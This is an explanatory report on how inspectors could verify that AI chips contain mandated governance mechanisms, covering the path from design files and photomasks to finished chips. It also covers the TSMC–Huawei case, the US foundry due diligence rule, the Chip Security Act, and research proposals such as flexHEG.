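# Checking photomasks and tape-out data before AI chips are made

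## From chip design to mask to finished chip

A photomask is a patterned plate that a factory uses to print one layer of a computer chip onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. An advanced chip takes dozens of masks, and their patterns derive from a data file that the chip's designer gives the manufacturer. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would require companies to build a particular circuit or feature, called a mandated mechanism, into AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the chips contain it. They could check the data file and the masks before production, then monitor the masks while the factory uses them. Or they could examine a random selection of finished chips, a method called post-production sampling.

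### What a chip might have to contain

One candidate is a location check, in which a server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A usage meter would count, for example, arithmetic operations or the data passing between chips, and keep a signed record for an inspector. A licence check would slow or stop the chip unless the owner had recently loaded a valid permit.

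All of these mechanisms reduce the owner's privacy or freedom of use, so a designer who wants to please customers may have reason to leave the mechanism out or weaken it. Observing a chip's behaviour is not enough to show that the mechanism is present, because software holding the right key could answer a location check correctly without any of the protected circuitry. Even a complete licence circuit could have an unconnected output wire and so have no effect on the chip. An inspector therefore has to establish both that the mechanism is there and how it connects to everything around it.

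### From logic description to tape-out

Nvidia's H100, an AI processor introduced in 2022, is a convenient example. Nvidia designs its chips and pays a foundry (a company that manufactures other companies' designs) to make them. The H100's main die (one chip's piece of silicon, cut from a wafer) measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors.

Engineers design a chip with 80 billion transistors by writing a logic description in a language such as Verilog, rather than drawing each transistor. The description sets out what the circuit stores and computes at each tick of its clock. A trained person can read this text, so it is the best place to find out what a licence check is supposed to do. The designer holds the description and guards it closely, together with blocks from outside suppliers that sometimes arrive encrypted. At this stage, an inspector can compare the description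 with a written specification. Engineers simulate the circuit, and for a small block they can sometimes prove mathematically that a forbidden state, such as running at full speed without a valid permit, never occurs.

Synthesis software turns the description into a netlist, which lists small standard circuits, called cells, and the wires that join them. Much of the description's readable structure is lost in this step. The designer still holds the file, and a program can prove that the netlist computes the same function as the description, but engineers first have to declare certain additions, usually scan chains. These link the chip's one-bit memory elements so that a test machine can read and set them. An inspector would also want to know about scan chains, because someone who can set bits inside the chip may be able to bypass the mechanism.

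Other software then positions every cell and draws the wires between them on ten or more layers of metal. The result is the placed and routed layout, which consists of billions of flat shapes, each with a layer number. A standard check derives the transistors and connections that the shapes would form and compares them with the netlist. The designer holds the layout, but this copy may be incomplete because suppliers of memory blocks and standard cells often give the designer only a block's outline, and the foundry inserts the inner detail later.

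An inspector with access to everything up to this point could therefore trace the design from specification to layout by comparing each stage with the one before it. The job is much harder with only the layout, because someone has to reconstruct the circuit from unexplained shapes before checking whether it contains a working usage meter.

Tape-out is the hand-over of the finished design to the foundry as a layout file, in either GDSII or OASIS format. Once inspectors have checked and accepted a version, called the approved layout, they can compute its cryptographic hash, a short string that changes completely if one bit of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the file the foundry received. If the hashes match, the files are for all practical purposes identical. A mismatch doesn't prove that the design changed, because GDSII files contain modification dates, and saving an unchanged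 design again can be enough to alter the hash.

### From mask data to packaged chip

The foundry or its mask supplier then carries out mask data preparation, which turns the layout file into the shapes that a machine will write on the masks. The software deliberately distorts many shapes so that they print correctly, and it adds others. The mask data therefore do not match the layout file shape for shape, so a hash of the layout file cannot be used to check them.

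A mask writer draws each pattern with an electron beam on a blank plate about 15 centimetres square. The largest foundries run their own mask shops. Others buy masks from specialist firms, so two companies handle the masks before wafer processing starts. The finished plate is the first physical object in the sequence, and a mask shop can inspect it against the mask data. A mask set is all the masks needed to make one version of a chip. For the most advanced chips, a set has roughly 60 to 100 plates and by most estimates costs well over ten million dollars.

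Wafers are 30 centimetres across and move through the factory in lots of typically 25. For each layer, a machine called a scanner shines light through the mask, or in the newest machines reflects it off the mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. It prints one small rectangle, shifts the wafer and prints the next. Other machines then etch away material, deposit more of it or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The process repeats with the next mask. After about three months, a wafer carries about 60 dies of the H100's size. The foundry holds the wafers and a log of which mask was used on each lot, and on which machine. Inspectors could compare that log with their own list of approved masks, but they would be relying on the foundry's records.

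Testing begins while the dies are still part of the wafer. A test machine sends test patterns to each die through fine probes and compares the responses with those expected from the netlist. These tests are meant to find manufacturing faults. A die that passes works as its designers intended, but passing doesn't show whether they intended to include the mechanism. The test stage can also change the chip, because test machines blow microscopic fuses that permanently store identity numbers or switch off defective regions. The full H100 die, for instance, has 144 processing clusters, and Nvidia has sold one product with 132 of them active and another with 114, both made with the same masks.

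A packaging plant cuts up the wafer and mounts the good dies beside stacks of memory from other manufacturers. The plant may belong to the foundry or to a contractor in another country. The finished package then goes to the designer or straight to a company that builds servers. Comparing the chip with the layout file means opening the package, stripping the die layer by layer and photographing each layer, which destroys the chip. The firmware, the low-level software that a mechanism may depend on, can change long after the chip has left the plant.

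### Why check early, and what an early check misses

A mask prints the same pattern on every wafer, so if the mask set contains the licence circuit, every die the foundry prints from it will too, apart from random defects. A million dies the size of the H100 would take at least 16,700 wafers, or nearly 670 lots, and all of them could come from the same 60 to 100 patterns. Inspecting those patterns once takes far less work than inspecting a million chips.

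Checking only a sample of the finished chips reduces the work but may miss the ones that lack the mechanism. If 100 chips in a million lack it, a random sample of 300 has about a 3 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Timing also favours checking the layout file or mask, because an inspector who finds a problem there can hold up production, whereas one who finds it in finished chips may have to trace thousands that have already shipped.

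Duplicate masks and small dies both complicate the arithmetic. A large order may call for duplicates, because a mask can be in only one scanner at a time, and each duplicate has to be checked separately. The H100's die nearly fills the largest rectangle that a standard scanner can print, 26 by 33 millimetres, so each of its masks carries a single copy. A mask for a smaller die carries several copies side by side, and an inspector has to examine each one.

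The more serious problem is that inspectors who approve a mask set have examined only the masks, not the chips. To link the masks to the processors in a particular data centre, they need further evidence that the foundry used these masks for every layer, that nobody replaced one of the eighty or so, and that the company did not revise the design afterwards, as companies often do for ordinary reasons. This is why there is interest in a chain of custody, an unbroken record, backed by seals or surveillance, of where the masks have been and who has handled them.

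Even a perfect record of that kind would cover only the factory's printing steps. A change in the implant dose can alter how a transistor behaves without any change to a mask. A fuse can disable a correctly printed mechanism, and new firmware can leave it unused. If the mechanism is on a second, smaller die in the same package, it has its own mask set, and the packaging plant could leave that die out.

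Examining a finished chip avoids much of this, because it checks the chip itself, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. But it gives direct knowledge of only that chip, and any conclusions about the other million are statistical inferences.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill on chip smuggling, is probably the closest current legislation comes to mandating a mechanism. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but some still get there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded this to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

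The bill was close to passage that week but not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version in March 2026. By July, senators planned to fold it into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed the chip measures on the day of Huang's hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) wrote on 4 December that Scott's was the last approval negotiators needed and that the text of the whole package was expected within days. The final wording may therefore differ from the committee's.

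The bill's central term, "chip security mechanism", covers more than features of the chip itself. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), already allowed software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms. The examples listed in the March 2026 version include periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the passage and, while disclaiming any legal training, reads the list as options from which the Commerce Department chooses. The Congressional Budget Office's summary, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), also gives on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. If Commerce settled for audits or attestations, exporters could comply without changing the chips.

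The most demanding option is a chip that signals its own location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tracking does not necessarily require new hardware. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal notes that this software can track processors for government audits.

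The deadlines in the committee text also favour existing techniques. Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips, and could use only techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", which leaves little room for a circuit that nobody has yet designed. It would then have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms, which could include new hardware, and up to two more in which it "may" require them. Rehman points out that the 2025 text used "shall". If the bill became law in December 2026 with those terms intact, an obligation to put a new circuit on the die might arrive as late as the end of 2030, or never. An amendment by the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, also starts with an assessment, which Commerce would have to begin on the day of enactment.

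The mechanisms that the Congressional Budget Office lists all concern where a chip goes after its sale, rather than the masks used to make it, and an auditor counting processors in a data centre learns nothing about their circuitry. The committee text would require companies to report tampering with a mechanism, including attempts to disable or spoof it, but that duty concerns exported products. US export rules separately require foundries to look into some of their customers. The bill's most relevant provision for manufacturing would require companies involved in the "production, sale, or transfer" of advanced AI chips to answer the department's requests for information. That would seem to include foundries, so an official could perhaps ask one about its masks. However, the Budget Office expects the requests to cover information that companies have readily available, which falls far short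 of letting an inspector examine the masks.

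## The Huawei chips made at TSMC and the foundry rule that followed

A foundry already has the data an inspector would want, because it needs the complete layout to make masks. Even so, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, made processor dies that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei. US export rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production in 2020. The apparent violation came to light in 2024, after analysts took apart a finished Huawei product.

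### From a Sophgo order to a Huawei processor

TSMC's customer of record was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo submitted a design and TSMC manufactured it.

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes apart electronic products and sells its findings, later opened at least one Ascend 910B, among Huawei's most advanced AI processors. It found a die made by TSMC, as Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported on 22 October. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and TSMC then notified the US government, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024).

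The link to Sophgo emerged within days. Chinascope, summarising a French radio report of 26 October, wrote that the chips Sophgo had ordered were consistent with those in the 910B, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. The published accounts don't explain how TSMC made the match, but presumably it compared the die with its production records, which show who ordered each design. TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) reported that Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, and also cited industry sources who described Sophgo as a proxy. The US Commerce Department said only that it knew of the reports.

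By then Huawei had a large stock of TSMC dies. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that the company had obtained enough for nearly three million Ascend chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote of "millions" of dies in a letter that Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quoted in August 2026. Both figures are outside estimates, and the number of dies can differ from the number of processors because Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two dies in one package.

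Cutting off Sophgo did not affect dies that had already been shipped. On 25 August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. Notebookcheck reported that this processor also contained TSMC dies. TSMC replied that these dies were the same type TechInsights had examined in October 2024, and that it had not made them more recently.

### What the design data could have told TSMC

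Two separate restrictions applied to the order. Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to export AI chips above certain performance limits to China, whoever the buyer is. Huawei also faced its own restrictions. The layout file could have helped TSMC check the chip against the performance limits, but it was almost useless for finding out that Huawei was the real customer.

Size is the easiest feature to establish. The layout gives the exact area of the die, and a foundry knows roughly how many transistors each of its manufacturing processes fits into a square millimetre. Nvidia's A100, for example, which TSMC made on a 7-nanometre process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or about 65 million per square millimetre. At that density, a die of about 460 square millimetres would have 30 billion. Ordinary design software can also count the transistors from the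 layout. An engineer looking at the shapes would probably recognise the large, repeated blocks of arithmetic circuits typical of AI processors. The connections for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside most leading AI dies, are also distinctive.

Performance is harder to read from a layout. The US limits are based on the number of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. To calculate this, someone would have to reconstruct enough of the circuit to count its arithmetic units and know the clock speed, which isn't in the layout file. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, acknowledged the difficulty in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS added that a foundry's contract with a customer may forbid the foundry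 to analyse the design file at all.

TSMC also had an older Huawei design to compare this one with, because it had manufactured the first Ascend 910 before the 2020 restrictions. Software can search a new layout for blocks that match those in an older one. But a thorough redesign would change most of the shapes, and confidentiality terms might rule out the comparison.

None of this would have established who the true customer was. File names and logos sometimes give clues, but a front company can remove them before it submits the design. Even a close match with the Ascend 910 would only have been grounds for questioning Sophgo. A large AI die would not have seemed unusual for Sophgo, which sold its own AI processors. Evidence of Huawei's role was more likely to be in contracts, payments and shipping records.

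TechInsights didn't have this problem, because it found the die inside a Huawei product. Exposing the arrangement took both the teardown, which showed where the die had ended up, and TSMC's records, which then showed who had ordered it.

The affair is weak evidence that examining layouts before production doesn't work, since the published accounts don't describe TSMC trying it on this order. It shows that a company can hold a complete layout, make masks from it and print very many dies without anyone asking the relevant question. An inspector looking for a mandated mechanism would at least be asking a question the layout can help answer, whoever the customer is.

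### The rule of January 2025

The US government responded in January 2025 by adding 16 companies, including Sophgo, to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that cannot receive certain goods without a licence. On 16 January, BIS also published a rule known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which companies had to follow from 31 January.

Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would combine HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. BIS concluded that this guidance missed some chips that had fewer transistors but still exceeded the performance limits. It also concluded that a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and then hire another company to package it into a more powerful product.

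The new rule reversed the burden of proof. It covers logic chips made with processes of the "16/14 nanometre" generation or newer, including many phone and computer processors as well as AI chips. BIS presumes that any such chip is a restricted AI processor for data centres. A foundry or packaging company needs a licence to export one to any destination, unless somebody acceptable to BIS vouches for the chip. BIS based the presumption on the process generation because a foundry always knows which process it is using.

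Three kinds of company can overcome the presumption.

| Who vouches for the chip | What the company attests | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | The chip falls below the performance limits | The designer's knowledge of its own product |
| The foundry, if it packages the die outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China | The packaged chip is below the transistor threshold | The area or layout of each die, and the foundry's knowledge of the package |
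| An approved packaging company | The packaged chip is below the transistor threshold | The contents of the package, with die data from the foundry |

The threshold is 30 billion transistors, added up across the dies in the package. For chips without HBM, it will rise to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Adding up the dies addresses the trick of ordering several small dies and joining them later. It also means a foundry cannot clear a chip by looking at a single die, so it has to package the chip itself or rely on a company that does.

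The original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. The list of approved packaging companies had 24, including TSMC and Samsung. A committee of US agencies decides who joins, considering factors such as a company's ownership and its record of complying with export controls. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China are ineligible because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

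Authorised status was meant as a temporary alternative for designers in Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries, provided they had no parent company in China or another embargoed country. These designers must give the foundry information about themselves. Every quarter, the foundry passes this information to BIS, along with the names and quantities of the chips it sold. The foundry also completes a vetting form, with questions on whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it appears on a US screening list, and whether a freight forwarder is named as the final destination. If any answer raises a concern, the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

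Design data therefore play a small part. They can supply the transistor count, although die area is often enough for that. The presence of HBM and the total transistor count across several dies are properties of the packaged chip. The vetting form relies on company records. None of these duties involves reconstructing a circuit, as a search for a mandated mechanism would, or taking finished chips apart.

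The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo order if it had been in force earlier. As a Chinese company, Sophgo couldn't have vouched for its own chip. If the die was about as large as other leading AI dies of its generation, it would have exceeded 30 billion transistors, and TSMC would have needed a licence even if it knew nothing about Huawei. A front company posing as a Taiwanese or European designer would be harder to catch, because it could seek authorised status and attest to the chip's performance itself. The vetting form would then be the main obstacle.

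### Objections to the rule

The fullest statement of the foundries' case is *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, wrote it with Barath Harithas of CSIS. They argue that the rule covers more than the industry expected, since even a chip far below the performance limits may be blocked if the exporter can't obtain an acceptable attestation. Foundries also do most of the work, because they have to collect information from designers, check what designers and packaging companies tell them, and report to BIS.

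BIS had anticipated some of this. In the rule, it notes that companies had asked for clearer instructions on how to check a chip's performance, and that the lists exempt many low-risk sales. It also argues that collecting reports from foundries limits the burden, because only a few foundries can make such advanced chips and they serve many more designers. That argument is reasonable on burden but less convincing on verification, because a foundry that reports what a designer says about itself may be passing on false information.

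Lin and Harithas think the rule greatly reduces the risk that customers will misdescribe their chips. They are more doubtful about whether BIS has the capacity to enforce it and the related controls on AI chips. They also mention reports that TSMC had gone beyond the rule by halting shipments of orders packaged at plants in China, even those run by approved companies.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

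The foundry rule's status became unclear in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of worldwide controls that the Biden administration had issued the same week as the foundry rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about which parts still applied. This mattered to foundries because the foundry rule created the presumption that a chip was restricted, but the Diffusion Rule required the licence to ship such a chip almost anywhere in the world. A foundry could argue that without that requirement it needed no licence, and so no attestation, to send dies to a designer outside China.

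BIS continued to treat the foundry rule as law. Authorised designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status, but that month BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. Applicants may then keep their authorised status for 180 days.

Pressure from Congress grew over the summer. In June, a senator from each party urged the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). In his August letter, Moolenaar called on the government to enforce the foundry rule. He wrote that the May 2025 announcement had left it unclear whether TSMC and its competitors could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required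 checks. Tom's Hardware described that announcement as a decision not to enforce the foundry rule itself. Morrison Foerster's account and the April extension suggest instead that the rule formally remained in place, but that it was unclear how far it applied in practice.

BIS tightened the rule in November 2026 as part of a package that also addressed Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in foreign data centres, the subject of its press release (BIS, 2026). The change, effective 19 November, bars foundries and packaging companies from vouching for chips from designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, other countries of concern, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These chips need a licence unless the designer is approved or authorised. The change was meant to stop Chinese-backed shell companies in South-East Asia from dividing AI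 processors into dies below the threshold and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026).

TSMC immediately halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a licence. Previously, it could check the computing power and other characteristics of some Chinese designs and conclude that they fell outside the controls, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Affected customers can generally still use older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, provided their chips need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC's new guidance also calls for closer scrutiny of parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, which might have exposed Sophgo.

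Samsung suspended some shipments too. According to 박 (2026), *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, the Financial Times named Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung's Chinese customers, but the volume affected is unconfirmed. The change also affects phone chips, which Chinese designers could previously export without a licence by showing they were not for AI. One industry source expected the US government to grant most licences for consumer phones, but warned that waiting for them could seriously disrupt production.

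## What proposals for AI agreements ask inspectors to check

The US foundry rule mostly concerns who ordered a chip and how large it is. If rival states agreed to require a mechanism in AI chips, they would have to establish whether its circuit is really in the chips, which is harder. Each state would also have to trust the result when the factory was on the other's territory. Researchers have published several plans for such agreements since 2023. Most would have inspectors check in the factory or test a sample of finished chips, and they hardly mention masks.

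### Where in production the checks fall

Some proposals mention the task without explaining how to do it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers how states could keep track of each other's AI chips. One option is for chips to report their own location, which works only if they leave the factory with the correct mechanism and enough protection against tampering. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists factory inspections to ensure that companies make only authorised designs and, separately, verification that new chips contain the required mechanisms "to spec". Inspectors would presumably have to compare the layout file, the masks or the chips with an approved design, but the list doesn't specify which.

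In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) imagines a treaty under which states must ensure that their AI chips have certain design features, including a unique identifier, and must report where the chips are. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random, ask to see the matching chips and check that nobody had tampered with them. They would do this at data centres and storage sites, in some cases soon after production. Video surveillance and informants would provide two more chances to catch a violation.

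The plan also includes "design information verification", a term from nuclear safeguards for checking that a building matches its declared layout. Baker would use it to look for secret rooms in chip factories and data centres, not to review chip designs.

Baker leaves to future research the question of how an inspector would establish that a chip contains the right circuits. In a footnote, Baker raises the possibility of inspecting the chip-making machines as well as the chips, to verify that the machines build in the required features from the start. This is close to a mask check. Baker expects inspecting the machines to be technically harder than inspecting chips, more disruptive to production and more worrying to companies with secrets to protect.

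### The flexHEG plan for overseeing a factory

The most detailed factory plan is part of a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all data and instructions passing in either direction. It could block forbidden uses and sign statements about how the owner had used the AI chip, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. The design would be public so that rival states could examine it.

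Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that a factory will follow it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) therefore propose an oversight plan, mainly for the factory that makes the guarantee processors. The factory's machines could be locked to the approved design, and an international body would have to authorise any other design. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc of countries might keep a representative on site. Staff would undergo background checks, including for links to intelligence agencies.

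Someone other than the manufacturer would then run automated tests on every guarantee processor. Chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen testing sites in tamper-evident packaging. Testers would examine perhaps one in a thousand finished devices much more closely. They would feed the device unexpected inputs, try to break into it to see whether it disabled itself, and image the chip in detail to compare it with the design. Random allocation would continue up to the sale, so that anyone who had corrupted a batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

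These measures protect against different kinds of cheating. If somebody altered every chip, inspectors would need good enough images of only one, and random routing would add little. If somebody altered a single batch, the resident overseers and the random allocation would matter much more. Aarne and Petrie calculate a 63 per cent chance that the sample would include at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance of finding the change could be considerably lower, because their proposal would let inspectors image only part of the sample, and a functional test can easily miss a hidden circuit that nobody triggers.

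The plan is vaguest about the locked machines, where masks would matter most. An etching machine can use the same settings for many different chips, because the pattern comes from the mask in the scanner. A lock tied to one design would therefore have to control which masks the scanner accepts, and somebody would have to check those masks first. The oversight plan doesn't mention masks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) leaves a similar gap. It suggests checking at the factory that hardware "matches expected designs" but doesn't specify what inspectors would compare.

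The flexHEG plan is still a proposal. Aarne and Petrie want the factory to make a trial batch first, under full oversight. After that, intelligence agencies and other groups would regularly try to defeat the process, with rewards for success.

### Why finished AI chips are hard to check

In a report published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues give reasons to doubt the imaging step, at least for the AI chip itself. They argue that even a state with extensive resources probably couldn't prove that a finished leading-edge chip complies without destroying it. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and they know of no nondestructive technique that can image all of this. They are unsure whether even destructive imaging is feasible, and its results would describe only the chip that was destroyed. Since there is no known way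 to prove that two chips are identical, taking apart dozens of them would not guarantee that the others were free of hidden changes.

They make an exception for chips that states build cooperatively, watching each other during design and manufacture. The argument therefore partly supports checking earlier, and a record of the masks could address one of its weaknesses. If inspectors knew which masks had printed a batch, they could learn much more about the rest of it by dismantling a few chips. They still couldn't prove that any two chips were identical, because implants and fuses can differ, but they would have a physical reason to expect the same circuits.

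"No guarantee" is also a strict standard. Harack and colleagues accept in a footnote that random inspection could seriously constrain a cheater who needs to alter a lot of hardware. Random inspection is inadequate when the cheater needs to alter only one chip, such as one that would let an outsider read unencrypted data inside a protected group of chips. Researchers at Bochum have used imaging to find most of the deliberate differences between four finished chips and their layouts, but the newest of those chips used 28-nanometre technology, several generations behind current AI processors.

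Ben Harack later contributed to *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, April 2026), which surveys attacks from design through to manufacture. It concludes that no single existing countermeasure gives enough protection and recommends combining several, with the strongest assurance for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most damage. In the example of the protected group, that would probably mean checking the chips that guard its boundary more thoroughly than those doing arithmetic inside. The abstract doesn't mention masks or mask data, though a threat model with this scope would be incomplete without them.

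Tiering is sensible when imaging is slow and destroys what it examines. It also forces states to agree in advance on which attacks they fear most. A state worried about secret training of large models needs to find thousands of altered chips, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a single altered chip might be enough to steal a powerful model.

### On the AI die or on a separate chip

How much circuitry an inspector has to examine depends heavily on where the mechanism sits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three designs for a circuit that meters computation and finds that none is ready for use.

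One design scatters small licence-checking blocks across the AI die. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 of them would add less than 1 per cent to the transistor count of a chip like the H100. Using so many blocks makes the mechanism hard to disable, but an inspector would have 10,000 places to check, and each block has to control the logic around it. The blocks would keep the public keys for checking licences in mask ROM, memory whose contents are set by the pattern on a mask. A company could alter that pattern to substitute its own key and issue its own licences, while every circuit still appeared to be in place. An inspector would therefore have to check the stored bits as well as the circuitry.

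Another design uses performance counters that the H100 already has. That would be cheap and might require no change to the masks. But software can reach the counters through the chip's firmware, and they were meant for debugging. Inspectors who confirmed that the masks contain the counters would still know little about whether anyone could falsify the readings. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined opponent.

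The third approach, flexHEG, concentrates the mechanism in a single guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares putting this processor on the AI die with putting it on a separate chip. On the AI die, it would be "on the same mask" as everything else, so nobody could divert some of the AI chips before a later step added the processor. Signals that stay within one die are also harder to tamper with. The brief remark about the mask is the clearest reference to masks in the flexHEG proposal, and it concerns diversion rather than inspection.

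However, the AI chip's designer would have to cooperate, and outsiders would find a deeply integrated mechanism difficult to audit. Petrie and Aarne suggest confining the mechanism to a dedicated block, whose design the company could publish while keeping the rest secret. That would help, but an inspector would still need to see part of the secret design, because even a working guarantee processor is useless if other wires on the die let data bypass it.

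A separate chip largely avoids this problem because it would have its own, much simpler mask set, which inspectors could examine without seeing the AI chip's layout. Petrie and Aarne also propose comparing the published design with scans of randomly selected chips. Alternatively, a device could contain guarantee processors from three manufacturers, all running the same instructions, so that two uncompromised ones could outvote a compromised one. They prefer an arrangement in which data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through the guarantee processor, or a buffer it can read directly, so that the AI chip doesn't need to be trustworthy. One way to arrange this is to replace the network controller, which connects an AI chip to others in the data centre.

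Using a separate small chip adds work at assembly. Even if its masks are correct, a factory may not have fitted one to every AI chip, or may have left another route for the data. Inspectors would have to check the assembled devices and then rely on the enclosure to keep them unchanged. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne expect chips fitted after manufacture to need extra supply-chain security.

A separate chip would be faster to introduce, though, because it could be added to AI chips that already exist. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace other chips in the most advanced AI development between 3.7 and 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work on them.

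The case for making the small chip with older technology comes mainly from Harack and colleagues. Inspectors can reliably image simple chips with much larger features, so a state could examine one for itself instead of trusting a foreign factory. The system could then work without everyone having to trust the fast AI chip, whose design is secret. But the small chip's simplicity and larger features may also make it easy to attack, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that relatively unsophisticated attackers might succeed.

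Speed is another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell, a newer AI chip than the H100. The processor might also replace the network controller, which can handle up to 800 gigabits of data per second. A chip simple enough to verify under a microscope may well be too slow for either job. Older technology is probably better suited to narrow tasks, such as checking a licence or signing a reply to a location check, than to continuously monitoring everything an AI chip does.

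### Would states and companies allow the access?

Foundries such as TSMC and designers such as Nvidia stay ahead of competitors partly through trade secrets. Inspectors who watched them design and make a leading-edge chip might learn those secrets, which the companies' home governments would see as an economic and perhaps a military danger. Harack and colleagues expect "intense pushback" unless somebody develops a way to verify production without revealing trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring AI hardware may be politically difficult because of the access it needs. Inspecting masks would be especially sensitive because their patterns combine the designer's layout with the foundry's corrections to make it print properly, so an inspector with the mask data could learn something valuable about both companies.

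Baker replies that states have accepted comparable intrusions before. Nearly all agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also tolerated inspectors working close to sensitive equipment. The strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, so an AI agreement could start with limited checks and add more as confidence grew. Baker concedes that governments were giving AI security a lower priority in 2023 and would probably accept less intrusion.

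The cost argument is less secure. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost less than nuclear safeguards or a similar amount, where "similar" means anything under ten times as much. Even if there were 2.5 billion AI chips in the world, a deliberately high figure, inspectors would examine between 58,000 and 580,000 a year. But Baker assumes that inspectors can monitor a factory's output without interrupting production, and that examining one chip puts a hundred out of use for a day. If Harack and colleagues are right that only destructive imaging can reveal the circuits, the same programme would mean taking apart up to 580,000 chips a year. That would be a tiny share of the total but an enormous amount of laboratory work.

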